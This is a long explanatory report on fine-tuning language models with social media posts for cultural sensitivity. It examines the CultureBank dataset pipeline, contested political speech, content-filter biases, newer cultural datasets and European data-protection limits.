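# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Social Media and Public Discourse for Cultural Sensitivity

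## What cultural sensitivity asks of a language model, and why developers turn to public discourse

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, and much of it is already old when people start using the model. To prepare a model to talk with people in a particular society, developers often train it further on social data, which includes posts, comments, votes, shares and other traces of public discussion. The aim is cultural sensitivity, a model's ability to recognise and respond suitably to the norms, values, history and current disputes of the people it is talking to or about. Much of that ability depends on socio-political context, which consists of the events, conflicts, laws and public arguments that give words their present meaning.

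The meaning of a song can change while its words stay the same. Soviet pupils sang "May There Always Be Sunshine", a children's song from 1962, at school and in Young Pioneer camps as a song about peace. On 13 December 2025, Dmitry Rykov stood alone in Yekaterinburg, a city in the Urals, with a handmade sign quoting a verse of it. The authorities fined him for "discrediting" the army, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian activist fined for ‘discrediting army’ over Soviet children’s song lyrics* (2025). In their report, police called the song a symbol of anti-war protests, while Rykov said its lyrics were about kindness and friendship. Such charges are common, and NeMoskva's *Fear Statistics. Part 1* (2025) counts 12,019 administrative cases for discrediting the army that Russian courts had heard by 1 December 2025. A model trained on Soviet songbooks could recite and date the verse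 correctly but still give a user in Yekaterinburg dangerous advice about displaying it on a sign.

### How a model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage, the training program takes a passage, hides what follows, and has the model assign a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the true word would have scored higher. If the model gave the true word probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. *Gramsci’s Nightmare* (Zuckerman, 2025) gives the example of "the car drove down the", after which "road" becomes more likely than "sofa". The model picks up both this kind of fact and stereotypes without anyone programming them in. Zuckerman reports that a model asked for a sentence about a woman is three to six times as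 likely to make her a nurse or teacher as a carpenter or engineer.

Continual pretraining repeats this process on new raw text after the original run ends. If the new text were Russian posts from 2022 onwards, the model would become more likely to predict words like "picket" and "fine" near the song's title.

Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts and answers instead of raw text, and trains the model to imitate the answers. A developer might write a question about putting the verse on a placard, together with a reply that mentions the prosecutions.

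In preference tuning, an annotator (a person who labels data) or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In a common version, developers first train a scoring model. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) should match the chance that a judge prefers A, so a gap of 2 points means a chance of about 88 per cent. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. On disputed subjects, the scores cannot distinguish judges who are bitterly but evenly divided from judges who do not care, because the gap is zero in both cases.

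Continual pretraining and both kinds of tuning can change all of a model's weights or only an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original ones stay fixed. Retrieval changes no weights. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents or posts and adds them to the model's input.

Public datasets exist for each stage of training. CulturaX is filtered web text for pretraining, Dolci Instruct holds about two million examples for supervised fine-tuning, and UltraFeedback pairs some 64,000 prompts with AI judgements. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled 5.6 million items from these and other collections by cultural content and found that this content becomes much scarcer after pretraining.

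### Four senses of culture

Researchers have to define culture before they can label it, and they have defined it in rather different ways. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 benchmarks (standard tests for models) and found four senses of culture. Sahu and colleagues adopted these four categories, and their datasets provide examples.

Culture as knowledge covers facts, traditions and symbols that a person could look up. For example, the Aya dataset, written by a multilingual community of volunteers, includes a question about the importance of the festival of Baisakh Purnima and of visiting Lumbini. Culture as preference means shared moral, social or political attitudes of the kind opinion surveys measure. In one example, a British user who hated the vote for Brexit asks the model what it thinks. Culture as dynamics is how people interact in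 a given setting. When a shy traveller about to visit the United States asks how to approach the locals, a useful reply depends more on tone and occasion than on facts about the country.

Culture as bias concerns stereotypes. One test item describes two women, Tanisha Jackson and Jenny Huynh, who arrive at a courthouse at the same hour, and then asks which of them abstains from drugs. Nothing in the text indicates the answer, so a model that picks either woman is relying on associations with the names.

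The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. AlKhamissi and colleagues file NormAd, a test of everyday etiquette in 75 countries, under preference, while Sahu and colleagues also use it for dynamics. When Sahu and colleagues had three people label the same items, agreement on the cultural categories ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Any figure for how much culture a dataset contains is therefore imprecise too. Still, the scheme helps show what the field neglects. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that most prominent benchmarks focus on knowledge and preference, probably because festivals and survey answers are easy to score.

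A model can be fluent in a language without knowing the cultures of the people who speak it. In the Portuguese part of CulturaX, 74 per cent of the cultural passages that Sahu and colleagues could tie to a place concern Brazil and 11 per cent concern Portugal. A model could therefore write faultless Portuguese after seeing about seven passages on Brazilian life for each one on life in Portugal. In Spanish, Spain accounts for 32 per cent and Mexico for 13 per cent, while in Arabic the largest share is Egypt's, at 19 per cent. These figures are more reliable than those for cultural categories, because in most languages human labellers agreed much more about places. Adding languages to a dataset brought in more places, but the overall share of cultural content eventually stopped rising. Translated mathematics problems add a language without adding any of its culture.

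A language model's fluency can hide gaps in its cultural knowledge. Zuckerman mentions a Kashmiri colleague who asks ChatGPT for story openings. The model writes good ones about a young man in London or Paris. When the setting is Srinagar, it produces generic details of a poor country that would convince an American but not a Kashmiri.

### The case for social data, and the case against

For many languages, encyclopedias are a poor source of the missing knowledge. Zuckerman notes that nine of the ten largest Wikipedias are in European languages, and that the tenth, in the Philippine language Cebuano, was mostly written by a program that a Swedish user created to produce articles about French towns. Surveys reach people who never edit an encyclopedia, but they take time to run and reduce a moral judgement to a point on a scale. Neither source would have recorded the new meaning of a children's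 song within weeks.

Social media posts and comments might supply the cultural knowledge a model needs. People write them on the day of the event, in dialect, with jokes, for readers who already know the background. Meta (2025), which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave roughly this justification for training its models on Europeans' public content. It wanted them to understand dialects, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm. The plan covered public posts and comments by adults in the 27 European Union countries (Fortune, 2025), and Meta's transparency page lists public content from its products among the sources it adds on a rolling basis. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in this argument because it holds the data. The argument does establish that the information is there, but leaves open whether models learn it through training.

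Developers could instead have a model generate the text they lack, but that seems a poor substitute where culture is concerned. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues read 52 papers on producing such text. Twenty-five used the words "diverse" or "diversity", but only one started from the circumstances of particular users, namely shoppers with limited English who misspelled their searches.

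One objection to social data is that users of Reddit and X are disproportionately Western, male and urban. Platform logic, the rules and incentives that determine who takes part and what is seen on a platform, filters them further. Another objection is that professional text can be less prejudiced. Zuckerman describes a comparison in which researchers tested models trained on different collections with questions about Arab and Jewish characters. The model trained on C4, a large scrape of the open web, favoured the Jewish characters; a model trained on the *New York Times* did so less, and one trained on Al Jazeera favoured neither group.

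Training on public posts also raises the question of consent. The Vienna-based privacy group NOYB complained to 11 national regulators in 2024 about Meta's plans to train AI on European data, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*, and the company paused before resuming in 2025. In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, the sociologist Nick Couldry calls taking such data "deeply colonial" in itself. Michael Sherbert, a member of the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, says in the same article that some Indigenous knowledge is passed on only by word of mouth and that communities deliberately keep some of it private. Collecting more posts would not capture the oral knowledge, and taking what communities keep private would wrong them.

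Zuckerman argues that models are conservative by construction because they fix in place the values of the people who filled the early open web. He includes himself among them, since his blog contributed about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to C4. His argument is a reason both to distrust web text and to want newer text by other people, which advocates of social data say they offer.

### Political language, and the trouble with nations

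People already use language models to help moderate posts, translate political speech and summarise citizens' responses to public consultations. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that nobody should trust models with such work until developers have adapted them to the political culture concerned. Zaghouani considers translation the shallowest level of adaptation. The next level is discourse, the local conventions by which an audience recognises irony, indirect dissent or a sermon with a political point. The deepest is ontology, Zaghouani's term for the concepts themselves. Models are good at translation and can sometimes mimic local discourse, but they are much less reliable with concepts, because training text rarely explains how a concept in one society relates to its nearest equivalent in another.

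The typical failure at this level is concept collapse, in which a model treats two ideas as one. Researchers doing fieldwork in Senegal found that Wolof speakers use *demokaraasi* to refer more to collective security and community solidarity than to individual choice between candidates. The Arabic *shura*, or consultation, involves religious and communal authority that the English "deliberation" lacks. A model trained on English parliamentary debates will probably misjudge an argument that relies on either concept. Zaghouani proposes keeping general language training broad and adding smaller, locally grounded datasets to teach political meaning.

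The paper is conceptual and tests no deployed system, so the ranking of the three levels is a reasoned conjecture. Its best argument may be that leaving a model alone is also a choice, because a model trained mainly on English text already applies foreign categories when people use it elsewhere. Zaghouani adds that representing local norms faithfully does not mean endorsing them, and that protections for vulnerable groups and bans on incitement apply whatever the local norms are.

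Developers also need to decide whom a model should be adapted to. AlKhamissi and colleagues object to treating countries as cultures and culture as a list of facts about them. One benchmark, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another, LLM-GLOBE, equates Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture", even for speakers in the diaspora. Several benchmarks treat a few annotators as representative of a whole group, and several take the majority's answer as the correct one, although anthropologists regard disagreement as a normal part of any culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose their benchmarks by hand, so their critique doesn't show how common these faults are across the field, but the logical point does not need a larger sample. Zaghouani's Senegalese example partly avoids the problem because it concerns speakers of one language rather than Senegal as a whole, but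 the phrase "local political culture" still implies a single culture. Developers can't ignore the nation either, and AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep it as one layer among several. For example, national borders determine where Russian law applies, but Russians disagree among themselves about what the song means.

### Four kinds of contest

Such disputes produce contested data, which is social data that informed members of the same society disagree about. They disagree about different things, and a response that suits one dispute can be wrong for another.

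Some disputes are about facts. Zuckerman describes a study in which five models rated the truth of pairs of contradictory claims from 0 to 1, for instance that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is billions of years old. Evidence settles the Earth's age, and a model should give the correct answer however many posts say otherwise. The number of people who hold a belief is a separate fact about those people. The study also had the models judge whether Donald Trump is a liar. That claim mixes checkable statements with a judgement of his character, which shows how easily a value judgement can end up in a list of factual claims.

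The British user's question about Brexit concerns a dispute over values. Trade figures are relevant to parts of it, but they can't settle how much a European identity should count against national control of the law. A model needs to learn the spread of opinion on such a question, and a suitable reply sets out the main positions and the reasons people give for them. Treating the more common view as correct would repeat the mistake of the majority-vote benchmarks.

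People disagree about what "from the river to the sea" means. The Executive Council of Australian Jewry takes it to reject Israel's right to exist, while activists call it a demand for Palestinian freedom and human rights. In March 2026, the Australian state of Queensland made it illegal to use this phrase or "globalise the intifada" to menace or offend. SBS's *Twenty protesters arrested for violating Queensland's ban on pro-Palestinian phrases* reports both readings. It also reports that several hundred people in Brisbane sang a 1988 pop song with the words "like a river to the sea", and police arrested no one. The next day, police arrested 20 people at a protest where the crowd chanted the banned phrase. By October, according to The Queenslander's *Second state joins bid to uphold protest slogan ban* (2026), police had charged more than 30 people, and plaintiffs in the High Court were arguing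 that neither phrase has a fixed meaning.

Dates matter as much as places. In December 2025, after the attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, London's Metropolitan Police and the Greater Manchester force announced arrests for the phrase "globalise the intifada", explaining that "the context has changed". A single label, hateful or harmless, cannot capture these differences. A model needs information about who used the words, where, when and to whom, and developers who strip those details from a post before training remove what would have settled its meaning. The current law, however, is a matter of fact, and the model should state it with its date.

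The Queensland ban also led to a dispute over who speaks for a group. The Queensland Government presented the law as a measure against antisemitism, and some Jewish groups supported it. One state politician who opposed the bill, Berkman (2026), said that the committee had excluded the Palestinian community, which the ban most directly affected, from its hearings. Jews also take different sides in the wider argument. Mulla's *British police forces to make arrests over ‘globalise the intifada’ chants* (2025) appears with a photograph of a "Jewish Bloc" at a Palestine solidarity march in London.

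Checking facts or listing definitions will not resolve a dispute of this kind. Zaghouani wants systems to separate factual verification, rhetorical analysis and value judgement. That division fits the other three contests fairly well but does not cover this one, which is perhaps why Zaghouani also turns to community review boards. In an answer, the model can at least attribute each view to the organisation or person who holds it and avoid sentences that begin "the Jewish community believes" or "Palestinians think". The problem is harder in a dataset, because people seldom state in a post whether they belong to the group, and the members who post most may have no mandate to speak for the rest.

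## Turning posts and comments into a training set

A TikTok comment has an author, a date, a video it was posted under and often an argument in the replies, but a training example keeps little of this context. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large attempts to turn such comments into training data. It includes the instructions, error rates and counts, so readers can follow most of how the comments were processed.

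They collected 34,000 posts and 720,000 English comments through TikTok's official research interface, dated May 2019 to August 2023 and found under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". They turned these into 11,754 entries, each a short structured description of what a group does in a particular setting.

### From sixteen comments to one entry

Suppose that sixteen people comment on videos about quiet Sundays in Germany, when neighbours object to vacuuming and drilling. These comments are invented, but the steps for processing them are CultureBank's. The first step would leave out two comments written in German. Shi and colleagues kept only English text because the open models they used were weak in other languages.

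A small classifier then picks out the comments about culture. Shi and colleagues trained it on 280 hand-labelled examples, and it classified 79 of 100 further examples correctly. It cut the 720,000 comments to 400,000. From our fourteen, it removes two and leaves twelve. It rightly drops "my upstairs neighbour needs this rule" but wrongly drops "try drilling in Stuttgart on a Sunday lol", which makes sense only to someone who knows the custom.

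Next, Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, fills in a form for each comment. The fields include the cultural group, the setting, who acts, what they do and why, and how others respond. In a check of 240 examples, 82 per cent of its answers were correct. The model is instructed to return nothing when neither the comment nor the video's description indicates a group, so a comment like "the landlord sends you a letter" is dropped unless the description indicates one. The model also marks each record 1 if the comment affirms the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

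A clustering program sorts the remaining eleven records by cultural group and then by similarity of wording, and deletes every cluster with fewer than five members. One of our eleven, about bottle banks on Sundays, falls in a cluster of three and is deleted, which leaves ten. Across the whole dataset, this step turned the records from 400,000 comments into about 13,000 clusters. The published counts don't separate merging from deletion, but a minimum of five is bound to disproportionately remove records about small groups and rare customs. The clusters are also loose, with an average silhouette score of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean better-separated clusters.

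Seven of our ten comments describe quiet Sundays as normal, and the other three are marked 0. A woman in Berlin writes that nobody in her building cares, a student writes that only older neighbours mind, and a man writes that his Jewish family rests on Saturday and resents a rule made for churchgoers. Another model, Mixtral, then writes one summary of all ten, under an instruction to include "only the dominating opinion" where opinions conflict. The result would be something like "Germans, in residential areas on Sundays, avoid vacuuming, drilling and mowing", with an agreement score of 0.7, the average of the ten marks. The summary omits the city, the generation gap and the religious objection, so only the score reflects the dissent.

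The last step is filtering. Shi and colleagues removed anything that scored above 0.2 for toxicity, insult, identity attack or three similar categories on Perspective API, an automatic moderation tool. A second classifier (77 per cent accurate on 117 examples) and a keyword list picked out subtler controversial entries, which people then reviewed. Another program removed personal information. The Sunday entry passes easily because the summary has already dropped the one comment that the filters might have flagged.

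Four annotators checked 200 finished entries and found 84.5 per cent of them meaningful and 93.3 per cent traceable, which means related information exists somewhere online. Shi and colleagues chose traceability over accuracy because self-reported customs are difficult to fact-check. That is a fair reason, but a widely repeated stereotype would also count as traceable.

### What an agreement score estimates

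A score of 0.7 estimates the share of English comments on this subject, under these hashtags, that a model marked as affirming the behaviour. It does not estimate the share of Germans who keep Sundays quiet, because the ten commenters are far from a random sample of Germans. They chose to watch and comment, some may be tourists, and one person can count several times because the pipeline counts records instead of people. Even with a random sample of ten Germans, the 95 per cent interval around 0.7 would run from about 0.40 to 0.89. More comments would narrow the interval but would not correct these sampling problems.

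Extraction errors push the score towards the middle. If the model misread the 1-or-0 mark as often as it misread the fields in general, a true score of 0.7 would average 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.63, and unanimity would average 0.82. Some of the disagreement in the dataset may therefore be noise.

The paper is also unclear about what the commenters are supposed to agree on. It describes the mark as agreement with the extracted behaviour, but the instruction to the model reads "1 = norm; 0 = taboo". The Berliner who says nobody cares is describing neither a norm nor a taboo. A tourist who complains about quiet Sundays confirms that the custom exists while rejecting it. A single number can't separately record whether people do something, whether they approve of it and whether the commenter likes it.

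The published entry on tipping in Japan, written as prose for training, wrongly says that customers customarily attempt to tip and that the practice is "highly controversial among the sampled population". The most likely cause is an optional step before clustering that rewrites negative statements as positive ones and flips their marks, so that opposite claims stay in one cluster. For example, "Japanese do not give tips" becomes "Japanese give tips" with a mark of 0. The instructions for turning scores into prose then suggest "highly controversial" as a phrase for low scores, although a score near 0 means that nearly everyone denies the practice, and a controversial practice would score around 0.5.

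In one of their tests, Shi and colleagues themselves used the score as if it described populations. They asked models whether the majority of a group would agree with a behaviour, and counted "yes" as the correct answer if the score was above 0.5. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 (65.4 to 58.9 out of 100). They thought this was partly because GPT-4 was more conservative in ambiguous cases. Because the answer key was based on comments, a model could also lose marks for describing a country more accurately than the commenters did.

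### What training on the entries achieved

Shi and colleagues rewrote 9,402 entries as short paragraphs and used them for supervised fine-tuning of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They then took 2,000 practical questions that the model had answered poorly, produced better answers using the relevant entry, and trained on those answers with either more supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation.

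In their own test, one model invented a client with a problem, such as an American traveller anxious about tipping in Japan, and the tested model gave advice without seeing the entry behind the question. GPT-4 then judged whether the advice implied the hidden entry. GlobalOpinionQA, an outside test, gives a cultural alignment score, which measures how closely a model's answers match those of a surveyed population. The score is 1 − √(½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)), where P is the model's distribution over the possible answers to a question, Q is the distribution in a country's survey, M is the average of P and Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Identical distributions score 1, shown as 100 below. In CultureNLI, the other outside test, the model judges whether Americans or Indians would say that one statement follows from another.

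| Model | CultureBank's own test | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureNLI, US | CultureNLI, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 62.5 | 83.6 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 64.7 | 85.4 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| Mixtral, original | 66.9 | 79.5 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| Mixtral, supervised fine-tuning | 67.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Mixtral, preference tuning | 68.7 | 80.5 | 56.3 | 55.4 |
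| GPT-4, for comparison | 66.1 | – | 80.0 | 72.0 |

Most of the gains are small, and the paper's table gives no margins of error. A rise from 66.9 to 67.5 on 1,169 questions is hard to tell from chance. The largest gain on an outside test is Mixtral's 2.3 points on GlobalOpinionQA. Preference tuning produced the best result on CultureBank's own questions and the worst on CultureNLI, where Mixtral lost 3.6 points for the United States and 5.4 for India. Those losses are an exception to Shi and colleagues' claim that the models trained on CultureBank beat the originals on both outside tests.

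Mixtral also got slightly worse at the best-supported customs. On the 70 test entries supported by more than 50 comments, its score fell from 73.9 to 73.3 after supervised fine-tuning and to 72.4 after preference tuning, so its overall gain came entirely from entries with less support. Perhaps its earlier training already covered the famous customs, and fine-tuning helped with obscure ones, where the evidence is also thinnest. The smaller Llama model improved on both groups of entries.

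Human judges rated the fine-tuned models more favourably. In a comparison of 50 pairs of answers, they found the preference-tuned Mixtral more culturally aware than the original in 36 per cent of cases, equally good in 49 per cent and worse in 15 per cent. The version with supervised fine-tuning beat GPT-4 in 46 per cent of cases and tied in 38 per cent. It tended to give short, specific advice, while GPT-4 produced long, generic lists. But the judges found it hard to choose, partly because they didn't belong to the groups in question.

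Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, on CultureBank and got mixed results. Its answers moved closer to national surveys, with its score on GlobalOpinionQA rising from 53.3 to 56.4. But its score fell from 38.9 to 27.3 on the hard version of CulturalBench, which splits each factual question into four true-or-false judgements and requires all four to be right. Averaged over all their tests, the trained model scored 56.5, above the untrained model (53.2) but below the untrained model when it was instructed to play a person from the culture (59.4). Yao and colleagues were promoting their own dataset, so they had no reason to tune CultureBank's results with special care. The losses were also smaller in larger models, and GPT-4.1 lost nothing on the hard version. Still, the pattern makes sense, because entries built from what commenters think should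 help a model imitate opinion more than get facts right.

### Surprise as a selection rule

People use the hashtag "#cultureshock" when something has startled them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their data may overemphasise striking differences, underrepresent the mundane and reinforce stereotypes. The extraction step adds to the problem because its instructions exclude behaviour common across several cultures. What Germans share with Poles or Koreans, which is presumably most of daily life, may never be posted under the hashtag, and may be removed during extraction if it is.

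The hashtags also favour the newcomer's view. One published entry, filed under "American", describes people in France feeling culture shock and being surprised by electricity bills and driving habits. Such material is more useful to someone about to move than to a German who wants to know how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour. It also rarely covers disputes within a society, because people don't tag an argument about their own country's Sunday laws as culture shock. The form has no field for whether the commenter belongs to the group, so a developer can't separate outsiders' comments from insiders' afterwards.

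When Shi and colleagues ran the pipeline on Reddit, they searched for a wider set of words, and the mix of topics in the cultural entries changed. Community and identity rose from 5 to 19 per cent of entries, while social norms and etiquette fell from 13 to 6 per cent. Neither mix is obviously a more accurate picture of culture.

### What the filters take out

None of CultureBank's 36 topics is politics, and religious practices account for 84 of the TikTok entries, against 952 for food and dining. The controversy filters removed only about a tenth of all entries, reducing about 13,000 to 11,754, and the paper doesn't report what those entries contained. More of the socio-political content probably never appeared under the hashtags, or was dropped when the summariser kept the dominant opinion. Some of it remains under other labels. Migration has its own topic, and the Reddit version contains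 discussions of LGBTQ+ rights.

The last step was small, but it treated "controversial" content as defective, which is doubtful because the word covers both a slur and a reasoned complaint that a Sunday rule favours Christians. A model that is supposed to recognise current disputes needs to be trained on such complaints, and it may also need suitably labelled examples of slurs to recognise them.

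Research on the much larger filters that developers apply before pretraining gives some idea of how such tools go wrong. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on English web pages that named identifiable people. A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. Perspective API, the tool CultureBank used, removed between 0.11 and 0.13 per cent of mentions in every group. This is only partly reassuring, because web pages about notable people are tamer than TikTok comments and CultureBank's cut-off of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, is strict.

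Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences from the web. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged. One described how the public of the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure overstates the systems' everyday error rate. Still, it shows that what a filter flags can differ greatly from what a reader judges harmful.

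The same audit covered guardrails, models that check text for risks while a chatbot is in use. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has "politically sensitive" as a category of unsafe content. This category made up 22.8 per cent of its unsafe verdicts on sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged. This affects anyone who wants to rebuild CultureBank, because Perspective API will stop after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A developer who replaces it with a guardrail like Qwen3Guard would be filtering the data with a model designed to flag political content.

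Dropping all filters would be reckless. Grok, a chatbot trained on content from the social platform X, has produced racist images of Black footballers and misogynistic slurs in Hindi, and Dehshiri (2025), in *In-House Data Harvest*, blames that content. She does not test the effect of the training data separately from that of Grok's other design choices, but the risk is plausible.

Some newer datasets keep the difficult material and label it. *ArPoMeme* (2026) gathers Arabic political memes from public Facebook pages that describe themselves as political, activist or satirical, and its documentation flags the offensive ones. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) deliberately includes what CultureBank avoided. Its researchers collected German political videos from TikTok and concentrated their labelling on posts that had since been deleted, since these were more likely to contain intolerance. Annotators recorded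 separately whether a post was political and whether it was intolerant, so users of the dataset can remove intolerant posts and keep the other political ones. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) takes its topics for a safety test from international value surveys, so the dataset includes migration, religion and political regimes whether or not they are trending.

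### How later pipelines differ

By 2026, most builders of cultural datasets preferred other sources to social media. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) examined 320 papers that contributed datasets and found two dominant methods. In one, people write or check questions based on books, local websites and similar sources. In the other, a language model expands a small amount of human material, and people verify the result. Social media remains important mainly for work on harmful language, where researchers need to see how people actually insult each other.

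*Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with CultureBank, used a model to propose questions and highlight its low-confidence answers. Nineteen Indonesians and nine Nigerians were paid to take part, and they could edit the questions, delete them or write their own. A Muslim woman from Java, for example, could change a question about Christmas presents in Indonesia into one about gifts at Eid al-Fitr in Javanese culture. CultureBank, which found posts through hashtags, would have covered those gifts only if someone had already posted about being surprised by them.

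Models found it harder to produce the answers that people gave in this way. DeepSeek R1, the strongest model tested, recalled 85 per cent of the Indonesian answers and 82 per cent of the Nigerian ones, compared with 91 and 92 per cent when people answered fixed questions. Web search didn't help GPT-4o, which did worse on the Nigerian answers with search (54.8 per cent) than without it (69.7 per cent). So at least some of this knowledge isn't readily available online, and more scraping would probably not find it.

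Training on the answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on CulturalBench's Indonesian questions by 19.2 points, but there were only 26 questions, so the gain amounts to five more questions answered correctly. The gains of about 7 points on BLEnD are much more reliable because that test has thousands of questions for each country. On the Indonesian half of BLEnD, however, training on the answers to fixed questions worked almost as well, scoring 73.2 against 73.6.

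Researchers who still use posts have changed how they find them. *Zhyper* (2025) draws on country and regional "Ask" forums on Reddit, where questions go to people likely to know the place. *CulturALL* (2026) searches the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for a region's name combined with a topic, and also asks annotators for unwritten rules and new slang from their own experience. It searches in Chinese even for regions abroad, so the posts it finds may again reflect an outsider's view.

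Other teams replace posts with written sources and generated text. *NileChat* (2025) uses a model to write stories, reviews and conversations from local news, proverbs and fictional personas based on survey answers. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues turn web search results into labelled examples for a specific task. They argue that survey questions on the importance of family do little to teach a model which Turkish comments are abusive. A model summarises the search results, and Zhang and colleagues rely on that model's alignment to keep the summaries accurate. They describe no further check, whereas CultureBank reported an error rate for each of its models.

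These changes deal with the hashtags better than they deal with disagreement. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) used a model to extract some 102,000 facts from academic articles. The aim was to include only what social scientists widely accept, leaving out idiosyncratic opinions and findings that lack consensus. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) requires annotators who grew up in a culture and still live in it, which should reduce the clichés. But it also requires short answers so that a computer can mark them, and these leave little room for disagreement, such as that of the man whose family rests on Saturday.

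Yao and colleagues go furthest in building consensus into the data. In their method, a model plays 21 people, among them three experts on the culture, and scores each candidate answer y to a question x by log p(c|x, y) − log p(c|x), where c is the culture. The score is high when the answer greatly raises the probability the model gives to that culture. Raising the probability of "China" from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, gives a score of log 4, or about 1.4. Averaging over the 21 roles rewards what they agree on, and a second term rewards distance from other cultures. The method therefore turns CultureBank's two biases, towards the majority and towards the distinctive, into explicit goals, and uses simulated people in place of commenters. An answer that a model immediately associates with China may well be a stereotype. However, native annotators rated this dataset as more accurate than its competitors.

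### What developers may collect

CultureBank needed TikTok's permission to use its comments, and TikTok granted access through its research interface. Stanford processed the raw comments internally, while IBM, a partner in the project, gave only high-level feedback and did not handle the data. The finished entries, code and models are public, so they are available to far more people than the raw comments the team collected. *Zhyper* worked from a bulk copy of Reddit that a user had posted online, covering 20,000 forums up to December 2024. Deleting a comment from Reddit today doesn't remove it from such a copy. *ArPoMeme*'s licence permits only non-commercial use and requires anyone who adapts the data to share it on the same terms, which allows academic work but rules out use in a commercial chatbot.

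Companies that own a platform don't need anyone else's permission to use its posts. As Dehshiri wrote in April 2025, other developers have to scrape, license or negotiate, while Meta, X and TikTok already hold the posts, along with records of what people scrolled past and reacted to. Days earlier, news had broken that Elon Musk's company xAI was acquiring X for $33 billion in shares, which combined the developer of Grok with its main source of social data. Meta had confirmed in 2024 that it trained on public text and photos going back to 2007, which few people posting on Facebook then can have expected. This concentration matters for cultural sensitivity because the companies with the richest records of public argument are also the ones whose selection of training data is hardest for outsiders to examine.

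European law is strictest about the data most relevant to cultural sensitivity. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, prohibits processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. The second may cover what a public comment reveals about its author, but not what it reveals about a neighbour. Developers can also infer traits that users never stated. Dehshiri cites research in which Facebook likes predicted users' race, sexuality and political ideology.

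To find out whether the people in a dispute belong to the group they speak about, a developer would have to record their ethnicity or religion, which Article 9 protects. CultureBank's approach partly addresses the privacy problem, since an entry that merges at least five comments and names no one reveals little about any individual. However, the developer still has to handle the raw comments first, and the merging also removed the minority's reasons.

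For ordinary personal data, companies usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Dehshiri argued that regulators and courts were increasingly rejecting this ground where people could not have expected their posts to train AI. That did not entirely hold, since Meta went ahead with its European training later in 2025 despite NOYB's complaints. Dehshiri also expects activists and minorities to say less in public once they know their words may be used to train a model. She gives no measurements, but if she is right, views that are already scarce in social data will become scarcer.

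Ziems and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking people directly. Their annotators signed consent forms, earned $20 an hour and could stop at any time, and the published data is anonymous. The researchers collected about 1,100 freely chosen answers from 28 people, who all found the work through the freelance site Upwork and could communicate in English.

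## Fine-tuning methods, their gains and their costs

Eleven hundred answers are a small addition to the millions of examples that developers use after pretraining, few of which concern culture. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65 per cent of their sample from the pretraining corpus CulturaX. The share was 12 per cent in Dolci Instruct, a collection for supervised fine-tuning, and 0.8 per cent in OpenThoughts, a set of problems for training models to reason. They call this narrowing the culture funnel. They conclude that trying to draw out cultural knowledge by prompting a finished model comes too late, because the later stages of training contained so little of it.

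### How much of the funnel is real

Command-A, an open model, tagged each item with one of the four senses of culture, "general culture" for looser references such as a wedding budget in rupees, or no culture. To check these tags, three native speakers labelled 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both scripts. The speakers often disagreed with each other, as noted earlier. On the same scale, Command-A's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. All these prompts came from the Aya dataset, so the check did not cover the web pages behind the 65 per cent figure.

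The comparison between stages is also uneven because Command-A classified web pages by their full text but classified examples in the later datasets by their prompts alone. This assumes that only cultural questions get cultural answers. A request for a bedtime story would count as non-cultural even if the answer were full of local customs.

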